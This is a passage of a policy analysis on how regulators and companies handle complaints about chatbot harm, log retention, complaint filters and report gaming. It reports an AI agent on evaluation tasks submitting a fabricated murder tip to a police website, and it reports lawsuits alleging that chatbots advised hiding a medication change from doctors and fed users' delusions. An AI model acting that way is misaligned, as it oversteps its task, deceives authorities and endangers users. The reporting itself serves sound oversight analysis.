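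Both sides may be describing the conversations accurately. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given harmful answers at other times. The logs show what it wrote, but the court also has to decide what a safe chatbot should have written and whether that would have saved him.

Logs can settle more when the complaint is about specific advice. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a combination of drugs on the day of the overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). PPC Land reports that their complaint includes screenshots of his chats from April 2023 to the morning he died. OpenAI's records could confirm whether the screenshots are genuine and complete.

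The closest case to the Utah complaint is that of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy who died in February 2026. In October her parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams towards zero and gives the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

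A schedule with doses and dates is far easier to check than a claim that a chatbot was too agreeable. But the log can't prove that she would have lived on the full dose, because people who take their medicine sometimes die this way too. Pharmacy records or blood tests might show whether she followed the schedule.

### Keeping the evidence without keeping everything

The main objection to relying on logs is that companies would have to keep very private conversations in case someone complains. A copyright case shows how far this can go. The New York Times sued OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI's models could reproduce the newspaper's articles. In May 2025, according to Willison, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant output, including chats that users expected to be temporary. The newspaper wanted to search 120 million conversations, while OpenAI offered 20 million and warned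 that they might contain addresses and passwords, according to The Decoder. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million, rejecting its argument that 99.99% of them were irrelevant. Millions of people had less control over their own conversations because of a dispute they were not involved in.

Investigating a complaint about harm usually requires the records of only one account, and the owner often consents to their use. But nobody knows in advance which account that will be. The Product Liability Directive gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A chat that the company keeps for 30 days will be deleted long before that period ends. Keeping every chat for years would preserve the evidence, but hackers could steal the chats and lawyers in unrelated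 cases could demand them.

A fixed retention period could be a reasonable compromise. A company might keep deleted chats for 90 days in an archive that it may open only for a complaint or a court order. It would keep them longer only if someone reports harm. Relatives should also be able to request the longer retention, because a person in the middle of a delusion may not complain for months. A relative's request to preserve a record should require much less evidence than a request to read it, because preserving it reveals nothing to the relative.

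An independent custodian could make the archive safer. The company would store the encrypted chats and the custodian would hold the key, so neither could read them alone. Giving sensitive information to a trusted third party also has support elsewhere. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to make governments' use of algorithms transparent to watchdogs and oversight bodies, which can understand the details better than most citizens.

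### Cost, missing evidence and weak claims

Reading the records can take a long time. Bowen Wan sent or received more than 1,500 messages a week on average in 2025, or at least 78,000 that year. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take over 200 hours. The search is much faster if the complainant can give a date or a subject. False complaints may also be quick to reject, since an investigator can soon see that an account contains no conversation about medication. Even so, a complaint body should require an account and a rough date before it asks for a search, or 40,000 vague letters could still overwhelm it.

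A company might also hand over only the records that help its case. The court can presume a defect if it discovers this, but it may not know that anything is missing. To make tampering easier to detect, the company could regularly send the custodian a digital fingerprint of each conversation, which is a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. If someone later changed or removed a conversation, the records would no longer match the fingerprints. The fingerprints would not help with internal emails or safety tests, which a court or regulator would still have to demand.

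Companies also worry about people who sue only to get a settlement. A company might pay $30,000 to end a case it expected to win if searching the records and fighting the claim would cost $50,000. The directive reduces this risk by requiring a plausible claim before disclosure and by letting the company demand evidence from the claimant. In many European countries, the loser must also pay at least part of the winner's legal costs. These protections work best when the dispute is about a single conversation. If the case is about the design of a whole model, disclosure could involve years of internal documents, and the company would be under much more pressure to settle.

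A complaint body could apply a version of the presumption without going to court. If the company didn't produce the conversation within 30 days, the complainant would win. Appeals Centre Europe already does this, but platforms can ignore its decisions and often send it no evidence. A binding award, even of a few hundred euros, would give companies a better reason to send the records. The rule would need an exception for chats the company had properly deleted at the end of the retention period. Otherwise people could wait until the evidence was gone and then complain.

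### Remedies that need no finding of fault

Some harmed people could get help without anyone proving that the company did something wrong. According to the directive's preamble, some EU countries already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. The directive also lets countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people injured by defective products when no one can be held liable or the company is insolvent.

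A fund for chatbot injuries could charge AI companies a levy and pay fixed amounts for certain kinds of harm. A levy of $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would raise $800 million, enough for 40,000 payments of $20,000. But OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, 14 times the number of payments, so the fund would have to decide whose illness a chatbot had probably caused or worsened. That is the hardest question in these cases. A fund is more practical for injuries with a clearer cause, such as poisoning after a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose.

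Remedies other than compensation can be quicker. Without admitting fault, a company can refund a disputed subscription or stop its chatbot from repeating a false claim about someone. In the Utah case, OpenAI could have temporarily turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats on the son's account and blocked it from giving advice about medication. OpenAI could have done both without establishing what had caused his delusions.

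Even this precaution could cause harm if the report were false. An abusive partner, for example, could file a report to interfere with someone's account. The company should therefore tell the user about the restriction, without naming whoever reported the problem, and let the user object. It should lift the restriction after a week or two unless the conversations support the report.

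## Do filters stop false complaints or real victims?

A company has a filter against false reports if it restricts a user's account only while the conversations support a report. So does a regulator that charges a fee, or an official who sets aside a letter because its writer sounds deluded. Any filter can also stop someone with a true complaint. Supporters of the fourth view expect a good filter to stop mostly weak complaints, while supporters of the first view expect it to stop mostly people who are ill, poor or easily discouraged. Much of the choice between the five views depends on which expectation is correct.

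The largest body of evidence comes from complaints about American credit reports. Few of these complaints are about AI, although many people have probably used AI to write them. But companies have tightened, loosened and then retightened their filters while handling millions of complaints, so some of the filters' effects are visible.

### The surge in credit complaints

Credit bureaus collect people's borrowing histories and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. The three largest in the US are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A wrong entry can stop someone from getting a mortgage or a flat, so people with errors in their records have good reason to complain. People with accurate but bad histories also have good reason to make false complaints, because they benefit if a bureau deletes the entries.

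The CFPB passes these complaints to the companies and collects their answers. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports 352,400 complaints about all financial products in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. One person can produce several of these complaints, because the CFPB's form lets people complain about up to four companies at once and each company counts as a separate complaint.

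The CFPB blames the surge on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge bad entries on their credit reports, and on social media influencers who urge followers to complain. It also blames AI tools that can act for a person, and new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. In its annual report, it says AI helps "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

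All of these probably contributed, but the CFPB has not shown how much each one added. Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Complaints about topics other than credit reporting also roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, to about 829,000.

The evidence of fraud is also weaker than it looks. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud, but one credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns, and more than 4,000 other companies together made the rest. People usually complain about more than one credit bureau, so the other two bureaus should have received many of the same fraudulent complaints. The first bureau may be much better at spotting fraud, or it may just suspect fraud much more readily.

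### What the CFPB changed in 2026

In February 2026 the CFPB put warning pages in front of its complaint form. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, the pages tell people to dispute a credit report error with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days. People must also declare that their complaint is true and give details that identify them. The CFPB described further changes in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). Anyone who creates an online account must now confirm an email address and a mobile number, and companies have clearer instructions for labeling their answers. The CFPB was also considering a new label companies could use to return complaints from people who seemed to be abusing the system.

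Sending people to the credit bureau first is reasonable if they haven't contacted it, since the bureau can correct its own records. But consumer groups object that the warnings appear before every kind of complaint, including those about mortgages and debt collectors. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Trump-Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes steps* (2026), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center argues that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require anyone to contact a credit bureau first. Industry groups also want to limit complaints from a single internet address. Wu points out that this could block people who use a library computer because they have no broadband at home.

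It is also hard to tell who has already tried the credit bureau. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), around 90% of consumers said they had already tried to fix the problem with the company. Experian's records confirmed this about as often, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% and TransUnion about 30%. Differences in consumers' memories are unlikely to explain such a large gap between companies. The CFPB is nevertheless considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who haven't disputed the error first. If the bureaus relied on their own records, someone who had disputed an error with all of them might get an answer from one and nothing from another.

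On 14 August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing complaint narratives, which consumers write in their own words. It argued that the narratives could mislead readers and needlessly damage companies' reputations because they are unverified and one-sided, don't represent consumers in general and don't always describe a breach of the law.

Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, replies that companies could publish their own side next to each narrative. The CFPB also published a narrative only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer. Letting companies respond is a good answer to the charge of one-sidedness, but confirming that the writer was a customer only partly answers the charge that nobody had verified the stories, because a real customer can still be wrong about what happened. The CFPB is right that narratives can't show how common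 a problem is, but they can show where to look. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using them to find larger trends while working as a data reporter at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom.

The old narratives are still public. People can also request certain data under freedom of information law, as Gizmodo did at the FTC, but they have to know what to ask for. The new measures do not seem to have ended the surge. In November, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) found that complaints to the CFPB were up and fewer consumers were getting relief.

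### Did more people get help in 2025, or fewer?

The CFPB and ProPublica used the same complaint system to measure relief in 2025 and reached opposite conclusions. "Relief" here usually means that a credit bureau reported changing someone's record.

| | CFPB | ProPublica |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of complaints closed with non-monetary relief | Share of complaints closed with relief |
| Finding | Rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025 at the three credit bureaus | Fell from nearly 20% to under 1% at Experian and by about half at TransUnion, but not similarly at Equifax |
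| Explanation | Credit bureaus changed more records than before, even though many people misused the system | Two credit bureaus did less for consumers once the CFPB stopped policing them |
| Weakness | The number can rise while each person's chances fall | The share falls if more of the complaints are invalid |

Both sets of figures can be correct. The CFPB sent companies 5.3 million credit reporting complaints in 2025. Even if all of them had been about Experian, a relief rate below 1% would mean it gave relief in fewer than 53,000 cases, so almost all of the 2.1 million must have come from Equifax and TransUnion.

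An increase in invalid complaints could explain part of the fall in Experian's relief rate. Complaints about credit reporting roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. If Experian had corrected as many records in 2025 as in 2024, and every additional complaint was false, its relief rate would have dropped from about 20% to about 10%. For the rate to fall below 1%, complaints would have had to increase more than twentyfold. Invalid complaints alone could explain TransUnion's fall, which was by about half. But TransUnion told ProPublica that it had also begun moving third-party complaints without enough documents to an internal channel, where the public can't see the results.

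The CFPB's other explanation is that companies used different definitions of relief, which was a problem in the past. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) compared about 8,500 complaints that people had sent to all three credit bureaus on the same day in July 2022, with the same text and attachments. Equifax reported relief in 53 cases, but 4,415 of its letters suggested that it had changed something.

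Different definitions can explain why two companies' rates differ, but not why one company's rate suddenly collapses, unless that company changed its definition. Experian did not answer ProPublica's questions about the fall, though it says it investigates all legitimate complaints. According to the CFPB's 2025 report, Experian was also returning more complaints with an administrative response, which doesn't address the consumer's problem. So the fall seems to reflect more than a change in how responses are labeled.

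The timing fits ProPublica's explanation. The CFPB's acting director halted nearly all of the agency's work in February 2025, and it dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion that month. Equifax, whose rate held up, had just agreed to a legally binding order to improve how it handles disputes. The pattern is suggestive, but there are only three companies to compare, and the order did not specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB.

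ProPublica also describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado who found her former husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. Her score fell by about 85 points, which threatened her plan to buy a more accessible home with her disabled father. She disputed the loan twice and then complained to the CFPB, but all three credit bureaus insisted it was hers. In December 2025 she wrote again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January.

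### An earlier filter and what it caught

The credit bureaus had already tried a strict filter in 2020. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) found that the bureaus set aside complaints they suspected came from a third party, such as a credit repair firm. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of complaints with reported relief fell from nearly 25% to less than 2%. The actual fall may have been smaller, because Equifax and TransUnion also passed many complaints to their dispute departments and never told the CFPB the outcomes.

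The companies looked for signs such as one email address used for several consumers, or wording similar to that of at least 20 other complaints within 45 days. But consumers may choose a representative to complain for them, so even a correct suspicion that someone else had sent a complaint didn't show that it was false. People also copy wording from the internet, and the filter stopped some complaints based on sample letters that the CFPB itself had published. Only a third of the complainants whom the CFPB could identify as unique sources received an answer to the problem they had described.

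Around the start of 2022 Experian and TransUnion relaxed their filters, and Equifax followed in the spring. The CFPB found that the share of complaints that led to relief then rose from 14% to more than 56%. If the blocked complaints had been worthless, as the industry claimed, letting them in should have lowered that share. The CFPB compared only complaints that got an individual answer, since the blocked ones had no chance of relief, and only answers from staff who had worked in both periods.

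That jump probably exaggerates the change, because Equifax wrote a much larger share of the earlier answers than of the later ones, and at that time it reported almost no relief. But relief also rose within each company, by about 22 percentage points at Experian and about 60 at TransUnion. At Equifax, the share of letters that described a change rose from about 52% to nearly 79%.

A harder problem is that the CFPB was publicly criticising the credit bureaus at the time, which may have made them more generous to everyone. Relief also doesn't prove that the original entry was wrong, since a company might find it cheaper to delete an accurate debt than to check it. The later complaints of people the filter had stopped are more direct evidence. Nearly 24,000 of these people got relief, though not always about the same entry. The filter clearly stopped many people whose complaints deserved an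 answer, though nobody can say what share of the total they were.

Filters that look for similar wording will probably make more mistakes now that people can use chatbots to write complaints. If two strangers each ask ChatGPT to write a complaint about the same kind of problem, they may get almost the same letter. A company that treats the similarity as a sign of an organised campaign would dismiss both complaints, whether they are about an incorrect debt or a chatbot's dangerous advice.

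### Who gives up

The credit bureaus rejected complaints that people had already sent, whereas other filters discourage people from starting. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the effects of closing local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by about 10%, but the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by about 16%.

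Suppose an area had 1,000 applications before the closure and 500 of them succeeded. After the closure it would have 900 applications and 420 successes. Making it harder to apply would have cut successful applications by 80 and unsuccessful ones by only 20, which is the opposite of what screening by effort is meant to do. Some of the 80 may not have given up, but applied without an official's help, left out evidence and lost.

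The effects were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings, and smaller among people with the most severe conditions. Most of the fall in applications came from crowding at the remaining offices rather than longer journeys, so an organization that lets its queues grow may deter people without intending to.

A disability claim can bring a regular income for years, while complaining to the FTC about a chatbot brings the sender nothing, so people may give up on complaints more easily than they did on benefits. The Utah mother had already failed to reach OpenAI, and she might have given up if she had then had to read three pages of legal warnings at the FTC.

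### Two failures to believe complaints

The harm from wrongly dismissing a complaint can far outweigh the burden of investigating it. For years General Motors sold cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, with an ignition switch that could slip out of position if a knee or a heavy key ring knocked it. The engine then cut out and the airbags stopped working. A fund the company later set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

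The New York Times's *Auto Regulators Dismissed Defect Tied to 13 Deaths* (2014) counted more than 260 complaints to NHTSA over 11 years about General Motors cars that suddenly switched off. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A panel declined because the numbers did not stand out from those for similar cars. Staff did not realise that the stalling engines and the failed airbags had the same cause, although a Wisconsin state trooper had suggested it in a crash report that year. General Motors engineers had classed the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, according to a 2014 investigation for the company by the lawyer Anton Valukas. That classification made the problem seem much less urgent. The company did not begin its recall until 2014.

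Candice Anderson was driving a Saturn Ion in Texas in 2004 when it left the road and her boyfriend died. She pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide, and she believed that his death was her fault until General Motors linked the crash to the ignition switch. A judge cleared her in 2014.

The UK's Post Office did even more to keep complainants apart. Independent operators run most of its branches, and from 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and operators' contracts made them responsible for the losses. Many operators who called the helpline recall being told that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions, and her shortfall doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft.

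British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself had brought most of those cases. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the operators had no access to the records that could have provided that evidence. In 2009 Computer Weekly published the stories of seven operators. Others recognised their own experience, and a group began to campaign together. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning the convictions.

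These cases are famous because the complainants turned out to be right, so we can't use them to estimate how often dismissed complaints are true. But they show how one dismissal makes the next more likely. Each time an operator repaid money or pleaded guilty, Horizon seemed more reliable, and the next operator was more likely to believe the mistake was their own.

The Post Office case is also a good reason to publish complainants' stories, since publication helps people find each other. It isn't always enough, because the complaints NHTSA received about General Motors were public throughout. But a complaint body could at least tell each person how many others had reported something similar. Someone who thinks a chatbot has told only them about a secret mission might find that number more useful than any reply about their own case.

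### When the harm makes the complainant less believable

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury won't take a Black man's word over a white woman's, despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. If a hearer has good reason to doubt someone who happens to be truthful, the honest mistake is bad luck and not an injustice.

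By this definition, the Post Office case is only partly a testimonial injustice. Some investigators may have assumed that operators were dishonest, but many people trusted the computer too much. The effect on the operators was the same, because when their accounts conflicted with the computer's records, people who trusted the records too much believed the operators too little.

The definition more closely fits people who say that a chatbot fed their delusions. Many people take a history of psychosis as a reason to doubt everything a person says. One result is what psychiatrists call the Martha Mitchell effect, in which a clinician mistakes a true but unlikely story for a delusion. It is named after the wife of President Nixon's attorney general. Her claims about wrongdoing in the White House sounded mad until the Watergate investigation confirmed many of them.

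A person who complains that a chatbot drove them into psychosis has to reveal the psychosis, and an official may then stop reading. The psychosis is evidence that something harmed them, but it also gives the official a reason to doubt their account. A pedestrian hit by a car doesn't have this problem, because a broken leg doesn't make their account any less believable. The Virginia complainant who stayed awake in fear of assassination was almost certainly wrong about the assassins, but ChatGPT may still have presented the stories as real.

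Disbelief like this can be a mistake in reasoning as well as an injustice. A sign of confusion should lower an official's trust only if it is more common in false complaints than in true ones. Suppose 20 of 100 complaints that a chatbot fed someone's delusions are true, and half of those 20 are incoherent. The table shows what happens if incoherence is rare or common among the 80 false complaints.

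| Incoherent letters among the false complaints | Share of incoherent letters that are true | Share of coherent letters that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 of 30 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| 75% | 10 of 70 (14%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

If incoherent letters are more likely to be genuine than coherent ones, an official who sets them aside is discarding the complaints that most deserve attention. Nobody knows whether they are. It is plausible, because delusions can make real victims incoherent, while someone who invents a complaint with a chatbot's help will usually send a well-written one.

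Fricker advises hearers to notice when prejudice may be lowering their trust and to correct for it. If they can't tell how far to correct, they should suspend judgement and look for more evidence. For complaint staff, the obvious evidence is the conversation, which lets them check whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion without first deciding whether the complainant is reliable.

Relatives have a different problem. The Utah mother had no delusions to disclose, but she wrote before most people had heard of "AI psychosis". Fricker calls it hermeneutical injustice when a society lacks the ideas a person needs to make sense of their experience. Before people had the term "sexual harassment", for example, women who suffered it struggled to explain what was wrong. An official who had never heard of a chatbot feeding a delusion could easily have filed the mother's complaint as a family quarrel.

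### When disbelief is right

Officials still have reason to doubt some complaints. The General Motors fund received about 4,300 claims and accepted 399, or about 9%. It rejected the rest even though the defect was real and the company had admitted it. Some of the rejected claimants had surely suffered serious crashes and sincerely blamed the ignition switch. If the fund had paid every claim, most of its money would have gone to crashes with other causes.

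A delusion can also affect how a person remembers what a chatbot said. Someone who sees hidden messages in ordinary sentences may honestly report that ChatGPT ordered them to leave home when it had only suggested a walk. An official can fairly doubt this report before reading the conversation.

False complaints also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If credit bureaus delete accurate debts for anyone who complains often enough, lenders know less about borrowers and may charge careful ones more.

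Believing a complaint too readily could even hurt the person who made it. Suppose a man writes that ChatGPT has revealed a plot against him, and a regulator replies that it is treating his allegations seriously. He may take this as official confirmation of the plot. Whether or not staff believe him, a better reply would say that the regulator is checking what the chatbot wrote and tell him where to get help today.

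Staff can't check the conversation if it is lost or the company won't produce it. They then have to rely on the complainant's word, which is when prejudice can do the most damage.

### Data that could settle the question

The credit bureaus' figures don't show how many real victims a filter stops, because the bureaus decide for themselves what counts as relief. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to take a random sample of complaints, including rejected ones, and check the disputed entries with lenders and consumers. The FTC did something similar in a study published in 2013, but it sampled consumers rather than complaints. About 1,000 people went through their credit reports with expert help, and roughly one in five got at least one report changed after a dispute. That suggests errors are common enough to produce very many honest complaints.

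To measure who gives up, the CFPB could show its warning pages to a random half of visitors. It should then compare the number of confirmed errors in each group, not just the number of complaints. Suppose 10,000 people see each version of the form. Those who don't see the warnings send 4,000 complaints, of which 1,200 are valid, and those who do see them send 2,000. If 1,100 of those 2,000 are valid, the warnings have removed mostly invalid complaints. If only 600 are valid, the warnings have turned away half of the real victims, and the share of valid complaints is still 30%. The CFPB introduced the warnings for everyone at once, so it can't make this comparison now unless it removes them for some visitors.

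A regulator that surveys a random sample of users to estimate reporting rates could also ask people who never tried to complain what stopped them. The survey would need a very large sample to find enough cases of a rare harm, and the answers would be as hard to verify as complaints. It would still give some idea of which groups don't complain.

For complaints about delusions, the most useful study would test whether the signs that make officials doubt people predict false complaints. Staff would record whether each letter was coherent, whether the writer mentioned a diagnosis and how believable the story seemed. With the user's consent, reviewers who had not seen these notes would then compare the letter's main claim with the conversation log. If half of the coherent letters and 30% of the incoherent ones proved accurate, a sample of about 200, split evenly between the two, would probably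 be enough to detect the difference. A regulator with access to the logs could finish this study in months and learn whether to treat incoherence as a reason to close a case or to investigate it.

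## Can patterns in reports be trusted when people have reasons to game them?

Gaming means filing, suppressing or relabelling complaints to gain something other than a fair answer. People who want to deceive officials can learn to imitate the signs officials use to recognize a true complaint. Gaming threatens the second view most, because an agency that looks for patterns relies on reports that nobody has checked individually. The agency's comparisons can still be useful when reports contain honest mistakes, but not when false reports target a single product.

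### Who sends false reports

| Sender | What the sender gains | Likely effect on a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Someone honestly mistaken | An answer to a real worry | Small, if people make similar mistakes about every product |
| Someone who exaggerates a real harm | A faster investigation or more money | Makes the harm look more severe |
| A business that files in bulk | Fees from clients | Inflates whichever kind of complaint pays |
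| A competitor or hostile campaign | Damage to its target | Creates a pattern about one product |
| An AI agent that files unasked | Nothing | Hard to predict |

Only some of the people who game reports invent their complaints. A user who lost a week's work to a chatbot's error may claim to have lost their job over it, because a body that puts severe cases first gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. The underlying complaint is still valid, so an official who notices the exaggeration shouldn't close the case. Bulk filers such as credit repair firms send some true complaints among the false ones. A competitor who invents victims sends only false complaints, but can do damage with far fewer of them.

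### A false tip that nobody wanted to send

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect, and asked the police to get in touch.

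Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited sending forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty, and that Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

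The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. The police have not explained why the website treated it as spam, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter would catch another such tip. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

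Investigators often judge a report by asking what its sender stands to gain. That question would not have exposed this tip, since neither the model nor Anthropic gained anything. An agent that comes across a complaint form about chatbot harm could also, with nothing to gain, fill it in with a believable story about a son who stopped taking his medication. One such story would do little damage, but software can repeat the task thousands of times.

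### Two people and 12,000 tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays for information about fraud. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, its sender can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, an average of 16 a day each.

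The same two people had been busy in earlier years, as Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* points out. Their tips distort the trend in both directions:

| Fiscal year | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 18,000 |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 27,000 |

The two people caused the total to rise by almost 40% in 2024, when everyone else sent about as many tips as before. In 2025, tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, but the two people's tips hid this increase in the total, which rose by only 8%. They may also have affected the SEC's list of the most common complaints, because senders choose the category themselves. Market manipulation leads that list with 28%.

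The SEC does not say why its heaviest senders submit so many tips or whether any were useful. They may want a reward, or they may sincerely believe they see fraud everywhere. An agency that knows who sent each report can correct the count without knowing the senders' motives, by showing the figures with and without the heaviest senders.

Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, the SEC can permanently bar people who knowingly lie to it or who make three or more applications for an award that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. Staff must warn the applicant about each of the first three such applications and allow 30 days to withdraw it. The SEC barred five people in fiscal year 2025. But the limit on applications doesn't apply to tips, so someone who never asks for money can send 6,000 sincere but useless tips a year without breaking it.

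### False requests to remove content

People are more tempted to file a false report when it takes effect before anyone checks it. Under US copyright law, online services usually remove material soon after receiving a notice, because they may otherwise become liable for it. In 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google said the men wanted to remove their competitors from its search results.

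Careless notices are probably a larger problem than malicious ones. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and about 28% more raised other doubts about their validity. Software sent most of the requests. The senders who used it benefited from sending many notices with little effort and faced almost no penalty for mistakes.

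The Take It Down Act, a US law of 2025, creates a similar incentive for intimate images, including AI-made fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. The request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent. The FTC can penalise a platform that fails to act. But the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, gives the person who posted it no right of appeal and, unlike copyright law, sets no specific penalty for a false request. A platform in doubt is therefore safer deleting the image.

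This is a great improvement for victims, since a fake nude can spread across a school in an afternoon. But a politician could describe a satirical cartoon as an intimate deepfake and have it removed before an election. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, refuse or later decide were false, so abuse will be hard to measure.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US charity that collects reports of child abuse online, sent platforms more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Removal took 2.6 days on average, or about 62 hours, though a few very slow websites may have raised that average. But these notices came from specialists and concerned content that few companies would defend. If platforms must now handle requests from strangers about adults within 48 hours, many will have to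 work faster, and the easiest way to do that is to check each request less carefully.

### How companies make complaints disappear

Companies can distort the pattern of complaints by discouraging people from reporting, for example by offering a refund in exchange for silence. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes 11 cases that year against firms and individuals who had impeded whistleblowers. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements that the SEC said had impeded hundreds of its clients from reporting possible violations. An AI company could similarly keep a dangerous pattern out of a regulator's files by settling quietly with families.

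Relabelling is harder to prove because a company may believe its own labels. General Motors engineers classified stalling cars as a customer convenience issue, and a chatbot company could similarly file "it told my son that we were dangerous" under feedback about tone. Each label might be defensible, but the company's monthly figures would show no safety complaints.

### How few reports it takes

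An invented example shows how much these methods can change. In the earlier example, delusions made up six times as large a share of the reports about chatbot A as they did for other chatbots. Chatbot B is ordinary, with a ratio of about 1.

| What happens | Delusion reports on the chatbot | Delusion reports on the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest reports only | 7 of 1,000 | 60 of 9,000 | about 1 |
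| A competitor sends 35 fake delusion reports about B | 42 of 1,035 | 60 of 9,000 | 6.1 |
| A, honest reports only | 40 of 1,000 | 60 of 9,000 | 6 |
| Someone sends 5,000 fake billing complaints about A | 40 of 6,000 | 60 of 9,000 | 1 |
| Someone sends 313 fake delusion reports about A's competitors | 40 of 1,000 | 373 of 9,313 | 1 |
| A's owner persuades 33 people with delusions not to report | 7 of 967 | 60 of 9,000 | 1.1 |

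Just 35 fake reports would make B look as dangerous as A. Hiding A's problem with fake reports takes far more. But if A's owner can reach the people who were harmed, silencing 33 of them works as well as sending 5,000 fake billing complaints, and it leaves no false documents to find.

Counting reports per user, or comparing only reports of the same kind, would defeat the fake billing complaints but not the 35 fake delusion reports. A test that is updated as reports arrive is no safer, because it is designed to rule out coincidence, not deliberate attacks. In the earlier betting example, 17 fake reports in a row from "young men" would turn the gambler's $1 into about $305, enough to raise the alarm.

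The easiest protection is to check some of the reports behind an alarm before acting on it. If staff contacted 10 of the 42 people who supposedly reported delusions about B, on average more than eight would be fake. Real people don't always answer, so silence alone shouldn't count against a report. Hidden signals are harder to deal with, because an agency that sees no alarm has no particular reports to check.

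### Why heavier fines can make reports worse

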